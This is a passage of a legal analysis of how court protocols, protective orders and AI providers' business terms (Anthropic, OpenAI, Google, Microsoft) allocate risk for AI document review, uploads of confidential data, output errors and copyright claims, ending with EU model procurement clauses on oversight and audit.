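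A week later, another judge of the same court approved a very different protocol in *James v. Cerebras*. Authors are suing Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, for allegedly training language models on pirated books. The discovery lawyer Kelly Twigger, in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, knows of no earlier agreed protocol that treats generative AI as a category of its own. A party that uses AI to decide what to hand over must:

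- identify each model, its version and where it runs;
- disclose every prompt, and any change to one within three business days;
- have a person confirm decisions on privilege, and check for hallucinations and misclassified documents;
- test a sample of the rejects large enough for a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of two percentage points;
- report recall, precision and elusion, and discuss corrective measures with the other side if elusion exceeds 3%.

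The usual formula gives a sample size of 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02², or 2,401 documents. The 0.25 assumes the worst case, in which half the rejects are relevant. Near the 3% limit, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.7 points, so the sample is large enough to distinguish an elusion rate of 2% from one of 4%. But meeting the limit doesn't ensure high recall when relevant documents are rare. In the example with 8,000 relevant documents found, an elusion rate of 3% would mean recall of only 21%. The parties will see the low recall figure, but the limit applies only to the elusion rate.

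The protocol also requires a party that wants to filter documents by keyword before AI reviews them to say so, compare the results with and without the filter, and let its opponent sample what the filter removed. The plaintiffs in *Schulte* had asked LinkedIn to drop its keyword filter. Beeler refused this request too, because the files of two of the 19 employees concerned came to about 800 gigabytes and the plaintiffs had not shown that the search terms were too narrow.

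Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) states the lesson in its title, but a court may still order disclosure that the parties didn't negotiate. Two days after Beeler's decision, the same court ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of the documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant while training a TAR system. Berman and colleagues expect courts to differ where no protocol settles the matter, so a party that wants the figures would be unwise to rely on a judge to order them later.

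Other parties have put off the question. In an antitrust case over health-care pricing, the *ESI Protocol Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts treats "TAR/AI" as one category and sets no error rate. It gives the parties 50 days from their responses to the first document requests to file an agreed protocol or competing letters. It also preserves the right to object that an agreed search method was badly carried out.

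### Why a contract can set a standard here

The Cerebras protocol requires a party whose AI system misses too much to discuss how to correct the system. This can change what the system does, whereas an indemnity would only require the party to pay. A requirement to discuss corrections suits document review unusually well.

A lawyer can read a document and decide whether it is relevant, and the parties can compare her answer with the system's. Lawyers disagree about borderline documents, but the parties can at least agree on who will decide and what she will know. The test also draws on the same fixed set of documents that the system sorted, so nobody has to predict how the system will behave next month. The shop chain's purchasing agent, by contrast, gets new orders every day.

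Mistakes in document review can also usually be corrected. The supplier can rerun the search and hand over what it missed before trial, whereas an error rate calculated after the drain cleaner reached the shelf would not have helped the customer. The opponent in a lawsuit also badly wants the missing documents, has lawyers looking for gaps, and can go to the judge already managing the case. Firms in an ordinary supply contract, by contrast, may not check each other's AI until something has gone wrong.

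A motivated opponent and an available judge are not enough if the protocol sets no figure to report or meet. The plaintiffs in *Schulte* were motivated and had a judge available, but their protocol set no such figure for LinkedIn.

### Cost and arguments about process

If a lawyer reads 50 documents an hour, the Cerebras sample takes 48 hours. A margin of error of five points instead of two would cut the sample to 385 documents, which she could read in less than eight hours. The extra 40 hours matter little in a copyright class action but could matter a lot in a dispute over one pallet of drain cleaner. The prompts may be a greater burden, since lawyers revise them constantly. Twigger also wonders whether a party must document every update to a tool that changes almost daily. She thinks only well-resourced parties could comply with the protocol.

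She said she would never have agreed to it herself. The prompts may be work product, which a party can normally withhold, and the federal rules don't require anyone to disclose them or an elusion rate. Cerebras's law firm also defends OpenAI in similar cases, and Twigger guesses that the firm preferred detailed rules to fighting over every AI question by motion. Here, a party may withhold a prompt only if it is truly proprietary and the other side's lawyers are allowed to inspect it.

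Holland & Knight (2026) objects that opponents and the government sometimes treat AI as a reason to demand more documents, although collecting and storing data is still expensive. The objection is fair against widening a search but weaker against testing a search a party has already run, because reading 2,401 documents costs little compared with processing several terabytes.

Negotiations can also be expensive. In the Massachusetts case, the parties met twice and exchanged drafts but still filed competing proposals, according to their *Joint Statement re Order Regarding Production of Electronically Stored Information* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *ESI and Deposition Protocol for Andersen v Stability AI* (2025) records a similar failure to agree on either the ESI protocol or the protective order. A fixed trigger such as 3% avoids some later arguments,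 while the flexible Broiler standard makes it harder for a bad search to pass because of a good number. In most cases, a modest sample, a blind reviewer and an obligation to report the result would probably provide most of the benefit. Disclosing every prompt is harder to justify, because the elusion test catches a bad prompt by its results.

### Putting the other side's documents into an AI tool

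A protective order addresses the risk that a party will put its opponent's confidential documents into an AI service that keeps them, trains on them or shares them. The lawyer Joel Bush (2026), in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*, compares the first federal orders that address this risk. The table also includes the *Cerebras* order, which Twigger describes.

| Case | Material covered | When a party may put it into AI |
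|---|---|---|
| *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council* (Minnesota, July 2025) | Confidential data | Never, if the tool is a generative AI platform |
| *US v. Jackson* and *US v. Navarro Hernandez* (Washington state, June and November 2025) | Protected material in criminal cases | Only if everyone who retains rights to the data has explicitly agreed to be covered by the order |
| *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* (Kansas, March 2026) | Everything produced in discovery | Only in a secure, closed tool, after giving the other side notice and a chance to object |
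| *Morgan v. V2X* (Colorado, March 2026) | Confidential information | Only if the provider's contract contains certain protections |
| *James v. Cerebras* (California, July 2026) | Protected material | Only if the tool does not train on it and meets industry security standards |

Fiorito's ban is the easiest to follow, but it also excludes secure tools. The Washington wording would bind the provider itself if the provider agreed to it. Bush thinks few providers will agree to an order in somebody else's case. He recommends the *Morgan* approach as the default for ordinary commercial cases.

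Archie Morgan is suing his former employer, V2X, for discrimination, and has no lawyer. Both sides appeared to be using AI. V2X wanted limits on tools that pass data on, along with a right to delete and a ban on training. Morgan proposed allowing any "secure, closed-circuit environment" whose terms of service ruled out training and human review. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, found his version too weak and V2X's so closely fitted to its own AI contracts that it was hard for Morgan to follow. She wrote her own clause, which allows a party to upload confidential information only if the provider's contract:

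- forbids the provider to store or use inputs to train or improve its model;
- forbids it to disclose inputs to anyone else, unless the service cannot work without it, in which case the recipient must accept protections at least as strong as the order's;
- lets the party delete all the confidential information on request.

The party must also keep written proof of these terms. The order doesn't bind the provider, so the party has to choose a provider with suitable terms. The condition on recipients is a flow-down clause.

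The phrase "storing or using inputs to train" could cause trouble because it might forbid all storage or only storage for training. The second reading seems better, because a right to delete information on request would have little purpose if the provider could never store any.

### Who can comply

A company with a business-grade AI account can often meet these conditions. The protective order in *Cerebras* states that the parties' enterprise accounts with ChatGPT and Harvey, an AI service for lawyers, qualify. Twigger stresses that this depends on the contracts behind those accounts, and that a consumer account with the same provider would usually not qualify.

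Morgan probably can't comply. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that her clause would bar most, if not all, mainstream free or cheap tools, and that a person without a lawyer might be unable to buy an account that qualified. Morgan is still allowed to use AI for work that doesn't involve uploading confidential information, such as legal research. But V2X says it interviewed or took statements from more than 30 witnesses. If it marks those statements confidential, its lawyers could analyse them with AI, but Morgan would have to read them himself.

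A party can therefore handicap its opponent by marking too many documents confidential. Dominguez Braswell warned both sides against this, and indiscriminate marking can lead to sanctions under the Cerebras order. These safeguards depend on someone challenging the markings, which is also easier for a party with a law firm.

In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas went further and restricted the use of public AI tools even with documents that nobody had marked confidential. The plaintiffs live near a chemical plant and allege that its emissions made them ill. They objected that losing access to public AI tools would raise their costs, but offered no figures, and Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell noted that the rule applied equally to both sides. They also pointed out that they could still post the same documents on a website. Mitchell replied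 that public AI tools spread information on a new scale and that nobody can effectively take it back. The residents were more convincing on this point, since an AI company can collect a document from a public website too. Mitchell argued more persuasively that companies will hand over less if they fear that everything they hand over will end up in a public chatbot.

As in arbitration, the other side has almost no way to detect a forbidden upload. Dominguez Braswell ordered Morgan to name, within ten days, any AI platform he had used with confidential information, because he had not shown that the name would reveal his legal strategy. V2X then had ten days to say whether it would seek a remedy. The order still depends on Morgan's honesty, and a remedy against him would not remove anything a model had already learned.

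The restrictions also protect people outside the case, at least while the parties want to enforce them. Mitchell noted that the defendants' employees, contractors and correspondents had not consented to having their data put into public AI tools. The Massachusetts protocol lets a party black out irrelevant patient names, after telling the other side. In both cases a company requests or applies the protection, and the company may have other reasons for wanting secrecy. V2X can also consent to the disclosure of any witness statements it marked confidential.

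## A model provider's business terms, clause by clause

Whether a party may upload a document under the *Morgan* order depends on its contract with the AI provider. Most businesses accept that contract as it stands, by ticking a box or starting to use the service. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business use of its Claude models, would meet some of the order's conditions. They bar Anthropic from training models on a customer's inputs or outputs, and require it to destroy the customer's confidential information on request, except for backups and anything the law requires it to keep. But Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow it to designate certain models as "Covered Models" and keep their inputs and outputs for safety reviews, even if it has promised the customer zero data retention, so a lawyer relying on that promise has to check which model her firm uses.

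Under the same terms, the customer usually pays when Claude gets something wrong. The main exception is a claim that an output infringes someone's copyright, which Anthropic will often defend and pay for without a cap.

### Duties on the customer

Clause D.3 makes the customer responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit its purpose before it uses or shares them, and for deciding where a person should review them. The customer must also warn its own users to check factual statements independently. Under clause L.2, Anthropic supplies its services and outputs "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate, complete or free of errors.

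Clause D.3 requires customers to evaluate outputs, but the terms set up no procedure for checking that they do, so the clause matters mostly after a loss. If the shop chain's purchasing agent ran on Claude and the chain complained about the drain cleaner, Anthropic could reply that the chain should have looked at the order. A customer that neglects this duty might also lose its copyright indemnity, because clause K.3 withdraws it to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's own breach.

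The duty also fits text better than actions. A lawyer can read a draft before she files it, but an AI purchasing agent may place an order the moment it generates one. To evaluate each output in advance, a person would have to approve every order, and D.3 leaves the customer to decide whether that is appropriate. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for what their agents do, including any purchases, and require customers to give agents clear instructions and limits and to review their actions. OpenAI added this clause on 30 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to technology companies' terms.

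Under clause K.2, the customer must also indemnify Anthropic against third-party claims related to the customer's inputs, and claims related to uses that the terms prohibit. The word "related" could be read broadly, because nearly every output starts from an input. If the woman who burned her hand sued Anthropic, it might argue that her claim was related to the stock data the shop chain had submitted. The chain would answer that her claim was about the product the model chose. K.3 excuses the chain to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach or violation of law, but it doesn't mention ordinary negligence.

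### The cap

Clause L.3.a excludes both parties' liability for certain categories of loss, including lost profits, lost data and the cost of buying substitute goods. It caps their liability for other losses at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Both limits apply to claims for negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law allows.

A cap based on past fees is lowest for new customers. A firm that pays $200,000 a year in monthly instalments has paid about $33,000 after two months. If it suffers a loss then, it can recover no more than that, even though errors are probably most likely in a new deployment. For beta services, Anthropic sets the cap at $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less, and owes no indemnity.

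Clause L.3.b lifts these limits for indemnities. This helps a customer facing a copyright claim, but it also removes the cap on what the customer may owe Anthropic. A firm that pays $5,000 a year and uses Claude in a prohibited way could owe millions if someone sued Anthropic over that use.

### The copyright indemnity and its exclusions

Under clause K.1, Anthropic will defend a paying customer against a claim that its use of Claude, or an output, violates a third party's intellectual property rights. Anthropic will also pay the resulting judgment or approved settlement. The promise covers the data Anthropic used to train the model, which the customer cannot inspect. The defence alone is valuable, because copyright litigation is expensive even for a defendant who wins. In exchange, Anthropic chooses the lawyers and runs the case. The customer must report the claim promptly, but can reasonably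 reject a settlement that requires it to admit wrongdoing or take on a continuing obligation.

Clause K.3 narrows this cover considerably, leaving mostly copyright claims. Anthropic doesn't cover a customer who knew, or should have known, that its use infringed somebody's rights. It also excludes claims that arise from carrying out a patented invention described in an output, and trademark claims over outputs used in trade. If Claude designs a logo that resembles a competitor's, the customer has to deal with any trademark claim itself.

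The exclusion most likely to cause trouble is the one for combinations. Anthropic does not cover a claim to the extent that it arises from combining Claude or its outputs with technology or content from elsewhere. Vendors of ordinary software use similar exclusions because they can't know what customers will connect to their products. But a firm that builds a product on Claude always combines it with something, such as its own code, a database or a search engine. If every combination counted, the indemnity would cover hardly any of these firms.

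A narrower reading of the exclusion seems better, because the terms expressly allow customers to use Claude in products for their own users, and the exclusion applies only where the claim *arises from* the combination. If Claude reproduced a magazine article from its training data, the exclusion would not apply just because the firm had also connected a database. It would apply if the database contained the article and Claude copied it into a report, because the combination would then have caused the infringement. The firm might still struggle to prove where the text came from. A dispute with Anthropic over this would go to a single arbitrator, so other customers might never learn which reading the arbitrator accepted.

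### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft on the same points

OpenAI's services agreement is similar. The customer is "solely responsible" for its use of outputs and for checking their accuracy, and the agreement generally caps liability at twelve months' payments. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI warrants that its services will conform to their documentation in all material respects. This helps the customer if a documented function stops working, but the agreement expressly does not promise accuracy. OpenAI's cap also has an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows the cap and the indemnity still in place in October 2026.

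Customers promise OpenAI more than they promise Anthropic. They must indemnify OpenAI against any third-party claim related to an application they have built on its models, even if they broke no rule. If the shop chain had built its purchasing agent on OpenAI's models, it would have to indemnify OpenAI against a claim by the injured woman, with no cap on the amount.

The customer's indemnity also covers claims related to "Customer Content". An earlier version of the terms, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, used that phrase to mean both inputs and outputs but required the customer to indemnify OpenAI only for inputs. If the phrase still means both, the customer's indemnity and OpenAI's overlap. OpenAI would pay if a copyright owner sued the customer over an output, and the customer would pay if the owner sued OpenAI over the same output.

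OpenAI promises its output indemnity to API customers, who build on its models through a programming interface, and to Enterprise customers. The clause does not mention ChatGPT Business, which the terms treat as a separate plan. OpenAI's exclusions are stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because Anthropic reduces its cover to the extent that a modification or combination caused the claim, whereas OpenAI's indemnity "does not apply" if the output was modified or used with other companies' products. Read literally, this means a marketing department that rewrites one sentence of a generated advertisement loses its cover for the rest.

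The table compares who gets the indemnity and how they can lose it.

| Provider | Who gets the indemnity | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers whose use is paid and follows the terms | Modifications, combinations, the customer's own inputs, use it should know infringes, trademark use, beta services |
| OpenAI | API and Enterprise customers | Modifications, combinations, ignoring or disabling safety features, inputs without rights, trademark use, beta services, synthetic voices made from prompts |
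| Google Cloud | Paying customers of listed services | Irresponsible use, use after notice of a claim, trademark use, customising a model with data the customer had no right to use, pre-release products |
| Microsoft | Customers of "Covered Products" | On configurable products, omitting a required safety measure |

Google Cloud says its indemnity has two parts, one for training data and one for generated output. The output part covers listed services, and for some of them only generally available versions of named models. The April list in Google Cloud (2026) included Gemini, the image generator Imagen and the video generator Veo. According to Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, the output part covers only paid use, not use on credits or a free tier. Much as the other providers do, Google warned in its terms for AI in office software, quoted in Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad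 Generative AI Indemnity*, that output might be inaccurate and was not designed to meet a customer's legal or regulatory obligations.

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets conditions for products whose safety systems the customer can configure. The customer must have implemented every safety measure that the documentation requires for the service that produced the output. These conditions don't apply to products with fixed safety systems, such as Microsoft's Copilots.

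These conditions probably affect how businesses use AI more than anything else in the terms. The caps and accuracy disclaimers contain no instructions about use. A firm considering switching off a filter that blocks too many harmless requests has to weigh the convenience against losing its cover. OpenAI creates the same incentive by excluding customers who disable or ignore its filtering and citation features. Google's notice rule gives a customer a reason to stop using a disputed output as soon as the copyright owner complains.

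### Terms that change during the contract

Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. A software firm may have promised its customers an indemnity for a year, relying on one that its provider could narrow a month later. OpenAI offers better protection against this, because it can't materially reduce the output indemnity in force at signing without the customer's written agreement. But it can leave new features out of the indemnity. According to ConductAtlas, it did so in autumn 2026 with Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions.

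Microsoft's cover is harder to follow. Until June 2026, its terms named Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, as a Covered Product. The June update dropped that sentence, according to SAMexpert, which tracks Microsoft's licensing. The cover may still apply, since a general definition could include the product, but a firm selling agents built in Copilot Studio can't be sure of that. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) doesn't mention the deletion in its June entries, and records only that the company "clarified" its Covered Product language in August.

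The choice of model can matter more than the choice of seller. Microsoft also sells access to other companies' models, some of which have come with their own terms. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms January 2026* found that Mistral indemnified customers against intellectual property claims, while Meta and Black Forest Labs required customers to indemnify them. A software firm that switched from a Mistral model to a Meta one could go from receiving an indemnity to giving one. In June Microsoft replaced many of these terms in the main contract with a reference to a documentation page.

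### How copyright became the risk that providers cover

In 2023, authors and artists were suing AI companies over training data, and businesses worried that using the outputs would expose them to similar claims. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI announced indemnities in the second half of that year. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) notes that OpenAI's version, "Copyright Shield", got favourable headlines. In December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The indemnities are now part of the standard business terms, and SAMexpert describes Microsoft's as a selling point for companies deciding whether to adopt its AI.

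The law gave customers good reason to worry. Under American law, a shop is directly liable for infringing copies its staff make, but not for those customers make on its photocopier. Newman and Sawicki explain that generative AI fits neither case well, because the user doesn't know which protected work a request might produce, and the provider doesn't choose the work either. Contracts can settle who pays before the courts decide who is liable.

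Providers are also fairly well placed to bear this risk. They chose the training data and can filter outputs that copy it, so they can often prevent infringement at the lowest cost. They are already defending their training methods in court and benefit from running related cases themselves, since a customer's weak defence could set a bad precedent. A copyright owner can usually sue the provider anyway, so even an uncapped indemnity may add less to the provider's exposure than it appears to.

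The size of a copyright claim is also easier to estimate than the cost of an error. American statutory damages can reach $30,000 per work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so a provider can at least multiply the maximum by an estimated number of works. It has no comparable figure for a wrong medical summary or a purchasing mistake.

### Why errors and harmful actions stay with the customer

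Providers mainly argue that they cannot see or control what customers do with a model. The same request to summarise a document might come from a student or from a hospital preparing for surgery, and the provider charges both by the amount of text. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* reports related arguments from vendors who use AI to produce work for clients: outputs are probabilistic, the customer's inputs shape them, and the fees are small compared with open-ended liability. Losses could also be correlated, since one faulty model update can affect thousands of deployers.

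Customers reply that the vendor chose to use AI, selected the model and is best placed to test it. If an AI coding tool introduces a security hole, they see it as no different from a human programmer's mistake. This argument is convincing against a vendor who delivers finished software, but weaker against the provider of a general model, who may not know that the software exists.

But providers see more than they used to. Anthropic can retain and review everything that passes through its Covered Models, and can demand information from customers to check that they comply with its usage policy. Microsoft revised its terms in May 2026 to cover automated classifiers for its AI services. A provider still can't learn everything it needs to know from the traffic. For example, it couldn't tell from a log of the drain cleaner order whether anyone in the warehouse checked deliveries. But a provider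 with access to the traffic will find it harder to argue that it could not have noticed a fault affecting thousands of customers.

Correlated losses can't fully explain the difference either. A ruling that a model's training infringed copyright could prompt claims against many of its customers at once, yet providers cover that risk without a cap. A more likely reason is that providers expect to face the copyright owners whatever they promise customers, while an accuracy warranty would create liability they can otherwise mostly avoid.

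A provider could make a less ambitious promise. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* suggests tying warranties to specific performance measures, with retraining or service credits as the remedy. For example, the provider could promise that an update won't raise the error rate on an agreed test by more than one percentage point, and refund a month's fees if it does. The refund wouldn't compensate the shop chain for a recall, but it would give the provider a reason to run the test before releasing the update.

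### A $5 million loss along the chain

A software firm pays a model provider $200,000 a year. The firm builds a purchasing agent on the model and sells it to a wholesaler for $500,000 a year. Both contracts have run for a full year, and each caps liability at the last twelve months' fees. The agent then orders perishable goods that the wholesaler can't sell or return, and the wholesaler loses $5 million.

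In the first case, the software firm is liable to the wholesaler and the provider's disclaimer holds. The software firm pays its cap of $500,000 and recovers nothing from the provider. The wholesaler bears the remaining $4.5 million.

Now assume that the disclaimer fails, perhaps because the provider broke an express promise about the model. The provider pays the software firm $200,000, the most its cap allows, which reduces the firm's loss to $300,000. The wholesaler still bears $4.5 million. If the arbitrator treats the software firm's original $500,000 loss as consequential rather than direct, the provider owes nothing, even though it was at fault.

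Suppose instead that the agent also writes the wholesaler's catalogue, and a publisher proves that the catalogue copies 167 of its articles. At $30,000 each, the damages come to about $5 million. The publisher wins against both the software firm and the wholesaler. The software firm has promised the wholesaler an uncapped indemnity for such claims, and the provider has promised the software firm one on terms like Anthropic's. If the combination exclusion doesn't apply, the provider pays everything. If it applies in full, the software firm pays the $5 million, which equals ten years' revenue from this customer.

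| Event | Provider bears | Software firm bears | Wholesaler bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad order, provider's disclaimer holds | $0 | $500,000 | $4.5 million |
| Bad order, provider liable up to its cap | $200,000 | $300,000 | $4.5 million |
| Copyright claim, no combination exclusion | $5 million | $0 | $0 |
| Copyright claim, exclusion applies in full | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

These figures leave out legal fees and hold only if each party can pay what it owes, which may depend on its insurance. The exclusion could also apply to only part of the damages. If two-fifths of the damages concerned articles in the software firm's own database, the provider would pay $3 million and the software firm $2 million.

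Other vendors' terms can leave the wholesaler much worse off. The *Master Services Agreement* of Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, makes the customer responsible for evaluating outputs in nearly the same words as Anthropic's clause D.3. It then disclaims all liability for the consequences of accepting an output or failing to review it. If the software firm's contract had such a clause and it were enforceable, the wholesaler would bear the full $5 million for the bad order. IPsoft, another software vendor, excludes infringement by AI output from the claims it covers. If the software firm's contract had that exclusion and the publisher collected its copyright judgment from the wholesaler, the wholesaler could bear all of it.

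Anthropic's indemnity also has a gap, because it protects the customer and the customer's personnel, successors and assigns, but not the customer's own customers. If the publisher sued only the wholesaler, the software firm would have to pay under its own indemnity and then argue that Anthropic's indemnity covered that payment. A careful software firm would settle this with Anthropic before agreeing to indemnify the wholesaler.

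The wholesaler could try to sue the provider directly, since it never agreed to the provider's cap. But in many legal systems it is hard to sue a firm for negligence over purely financial losses without having a contract with it. The software firm's terms may also block the claim. OpenAI's agreement, for example, limits the liability of OpenAI's licensors, and a software firm could use similar wording to protect its model provider.

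The contracts also give the provider much more reason to prevent copying than to prevent ordinary errors. The provider can lose at most $200,000 to the software firm over a bad order, even if the wholesaler's loss grows from $5 million to $50 million. It could have to pay a copyright judgment in full, so it has a reason to build filters against copying and to insist that customers use them. Competition and reputation also give it reasons to reduce ordinary errors, but its contract with the software firm adds little incentive.

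The contracts also affect people who didn't sign them. The publisher benefits from the indemnities, because they may require a richer company to cover the judgment. No such indemnity covers injuries from a product the agent ordered. The injured person can sue the wholesaler for her full loss, but if the wholesaler runs out of money, the caps limit what it can collect from the other firms to pay her.

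### How typical these terms are

Newman and Sawicki, two American law professors, provide the best count of the terms that ordinary users accept. They combined a venture capital firm's list of the 50 most visited generative AI websites with a law firm's list of products that its clients wanted to follow. Their research assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025. The final sample of 86 tools excludes services that rely on private contracts, such as IBM Watson, and cloud services such as Microsoft Azure AI and Google Cloud AI.

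Of the 86 tools, 75 have terms that require the user to indemnify the provider. Most of those clauses apply to any breach of the terms or to use of the service generally, and ten specifically mention AI output. Only the terms for Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot promise, in certain circumstances, to indemnify users for infringing output. The terms of 84 tools exclude or limit warranties, and those of 72 fix or cap damages. A few of the caps are flat sums between $50 and $500.

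The figure of two in 86 can't be applied to business customers, because the sample excludes the cloud services where many business indemnities apply. It does show how sharply providers distinguish between kinds of customer. OpenAI's Copyright Shield protects enterprise and API customers but not ordinary ChatGPT users. A freelance designer and a large agency could generate the same infringing picture with the same provider's models, and only the agency would have an indemnity.

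A provider would lose customers if it started suing them over their prompts, so many of the users' indemnities may never lead to a claim. Newman and Sawicki concede this but argue that if copyright judgments bankrupted a provider, a trustee acting for its creditors might have a duty to collect from former users. In their example, a jury awards $300,000 against the provider for ten infringing outputs, and the user who requested them receives the bill. Such a bill seems unlikely for any one user but would ruin most people.

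The available figures for business contracts are less precise. Mack reports 2025 data from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts for fairness. She compares an unspecified number of AI vendors' contracts with ordinary software-as-a-service contracts.

| Term | AI vendors | Ordinary software services |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
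| Vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Vendor promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Another 33% of the AI vendors indemnify customers against intellectual property claims. TermScout gave Mack only limited, anonymised access to its data, so her article doesn't show whether the AI sample is mainly large providers or small firms reselling their models. Small differences, such as the seven points on vendors' caps, may mean little.

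Software vendors capped their liability long before generative AI, and AI vendors do so only slightly more often. But AI vendors are much less willing than other software vendors to promise that the product will match its description or that they will comply with the law. The big providers' terms are better than average on these points. OpenAI promises that its service will match its documentation, and Anthropic promises to obey the laws that apply to its own provision of the service. Both also indemnify business customers for copyright claims, which two-thirds of the vendors in TermScout's data do not.

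### What negotiated deals change

A customer with enough bargaining power can get different terms. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises on technology contracts, hasn't seen any single approach prevail for work that vendors produce with AI. Customers ask for accuracy standards, testing and human review at set points, while vendors avoid guaranteeing results. The firm recommends dividing responsibility for a loss according to who controlled the conduct that caused it.

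For example, a vendor that writes code with AI would be liable for any security hole in the code it delivers. The customer would bear the loss if it changed the code without retesting it or installed it in an untested environment. A vendor that builds a financial model would be responsible for building it to specification, and the customer for bad data it supplied and decisions it made without an agreed sign-off.

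This kind of split can affect conduct more than a general disclaimer does, because each side has a particular task, such as testing before delivery or reviewing before use, and bears the loss if it neglects that task. Under D.3, the customer is also supposed to review outputs, but a customer that does so perfectly still has no warranty and little chance of recovering anything. Under the split Morgan Lewis recommends, a customer that does its part can still hold the vendor liable for the vendor's part.

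The split is harder to apply to agents. If the purchasing agent chooses a bad supplier because the wholesaler's instructions were vague and the model misread them, both firms had some control over the result. Logs will help only if the parties agreed in advance who would keep them and which failures each would be responsible for.

Negotiated deals also vary the caps. Morgan Lewis suggests keeping ordinary defects under the general cap, with correction of the work as the first remedy, and setting separate or higher caps for risks such as infringement, data protection and regulatory breaches. A purchasing agent's bad order would probably count as an ordinary defect unless the contract listed it separately, so the wholesaler would need to ask for a cap specifically for agents' transactions.

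Suppose the wholesaler gets a higher cap, at three times its annual fee. The software firm now owes it $1.5 million for the bad order, and the wholesaler's own loss falls to $3.5 million. But the provider's liability to the software firm is still capped at $200,000, so the software firm bears at least $1.3 million, more than two and a half years' revenue from the contract. It might respond by requiring a person to approve large orders, which would be an improvement. It might also raise its price or stop selling agents that can spend money. The higher cap doesn't change the provider's incentives unless the software firm can negotiate with the provider too.

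The US government has some of the best customer terms on public record. In April 2026, OpenAI agreed to a version of its services agreement for federal buyers that removes the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI. It also lifts the liability cap for fraud and for death or personal injury caused by OpenAI's negligence. Disputes follow federal procedures instead of private arbitration. Bargaining power doesn't explain all of this, since federal law generally bars agencies from making open-ended promises to pay. An ordinary company would have to negotiate for the same terms.

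Even so, the agency remains solely responsible for evaluating outputs, and the twelve-month cap applies to most financial losses. If its purchasing agent ordered $5 million of perishable goods by mistake, the agency would be in much the same position as the wholesaler.

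## Audit and information rights in public and financial contracts

Even the federal agencies with OpenAI's better terms have to evaluate its outputs themselves. To do that well, or to prove that a supplier broke a promise about its system, a customer needs information that usually only the supplier has, and the standard terms give business customers little right to it. In Europe, public bodies and financial firms are in a stronger position. Public bodies can use model contract clauses from the European Commission, and the law requires financial firms to have audit rights in their contracts for important technology services.

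### The EU model clauses

A city that buys an AI system to recommend which housing benefit claims to refuse can attach the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) to the purchase contract. The clauses are a voluntary working document. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page also offers a light version for systems that are not high-risk.

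The clauses closely follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements will not apply until December 2027, so a city that signs the clauses now can hold its supplier to similar duties by contract a year early. In the clauses, the supplier is the firm that sells the system to the public body. That firm may have built the system on a model it rents from a provider.

| Subject | What the supplier must do | Optional additions |
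|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify risks, test before delivery, and keep reviewing the risks until the contract ends | Give the buyer the information to continue this work afterwards |
| Data | Use relevant, representative data and look for bias | Let the buyer use the supplier's data to develop the system further |
| Documentation | Hand over technical documentation and instructions, and update them at least with every substantial modification | Write them in English; let the buyer copy them for internal use |
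| Logging | Build in automatic logs, keep those it controls, and hand them over at the end | Give real-time access to the logs |
| Human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | Adopt specific measures that the buyer lists |
| Individual decisions | Make the system transparent enough for the buyer to interpret its outputs | Help explain a decision to the person affected, if necessary with source code and data |
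| Public register | Nothing | Provide documentation that the buyer may publish |
| Audit | Cooperate, including with staff interviews and site visits | None |

The testing duty is probably the most useful. The supplier must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The city can also demand a test in its own environment, because a system that does well on the supplier's sample claims may do badly on the city's. But the supplier judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

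A drafting note warns that the data article assumes the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data sets. A supplier that rents a language model has never seen its training data, and the model's provider is unlikely to share it. The note tells buyers to make other arrangements if only the public body holds the data, but it gives no guidance on data that only the provider holds.

The clauses require an "appropriate level" of accuracy and leave the figures to a blank annex. The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, objects that the clauses contain no substantive requirements of their own, and says the 2025 revision hardly changed this. The Commission could not sensibly set one accuracy level for both benefit claims and traffic cameras, but a blank annex leaves the hardest drafting to the buyer, who usually knows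 less about the system than the supplier does.

These terms give a claimant no rights against the supplier if the city wrongly refuses her claim. The optional article on individual decisions would help her indirectly, because the city could obtain an explanation and pass it on. If the city omits the article, it may have to defend a refusal it can't explain.

### Audit, breach and remedy

The city may audit the supplier once per calendar year and for any substantial modification. It pays its own auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit reveals a breach. It may publish the conclusions, which could help other cities considering the same system.

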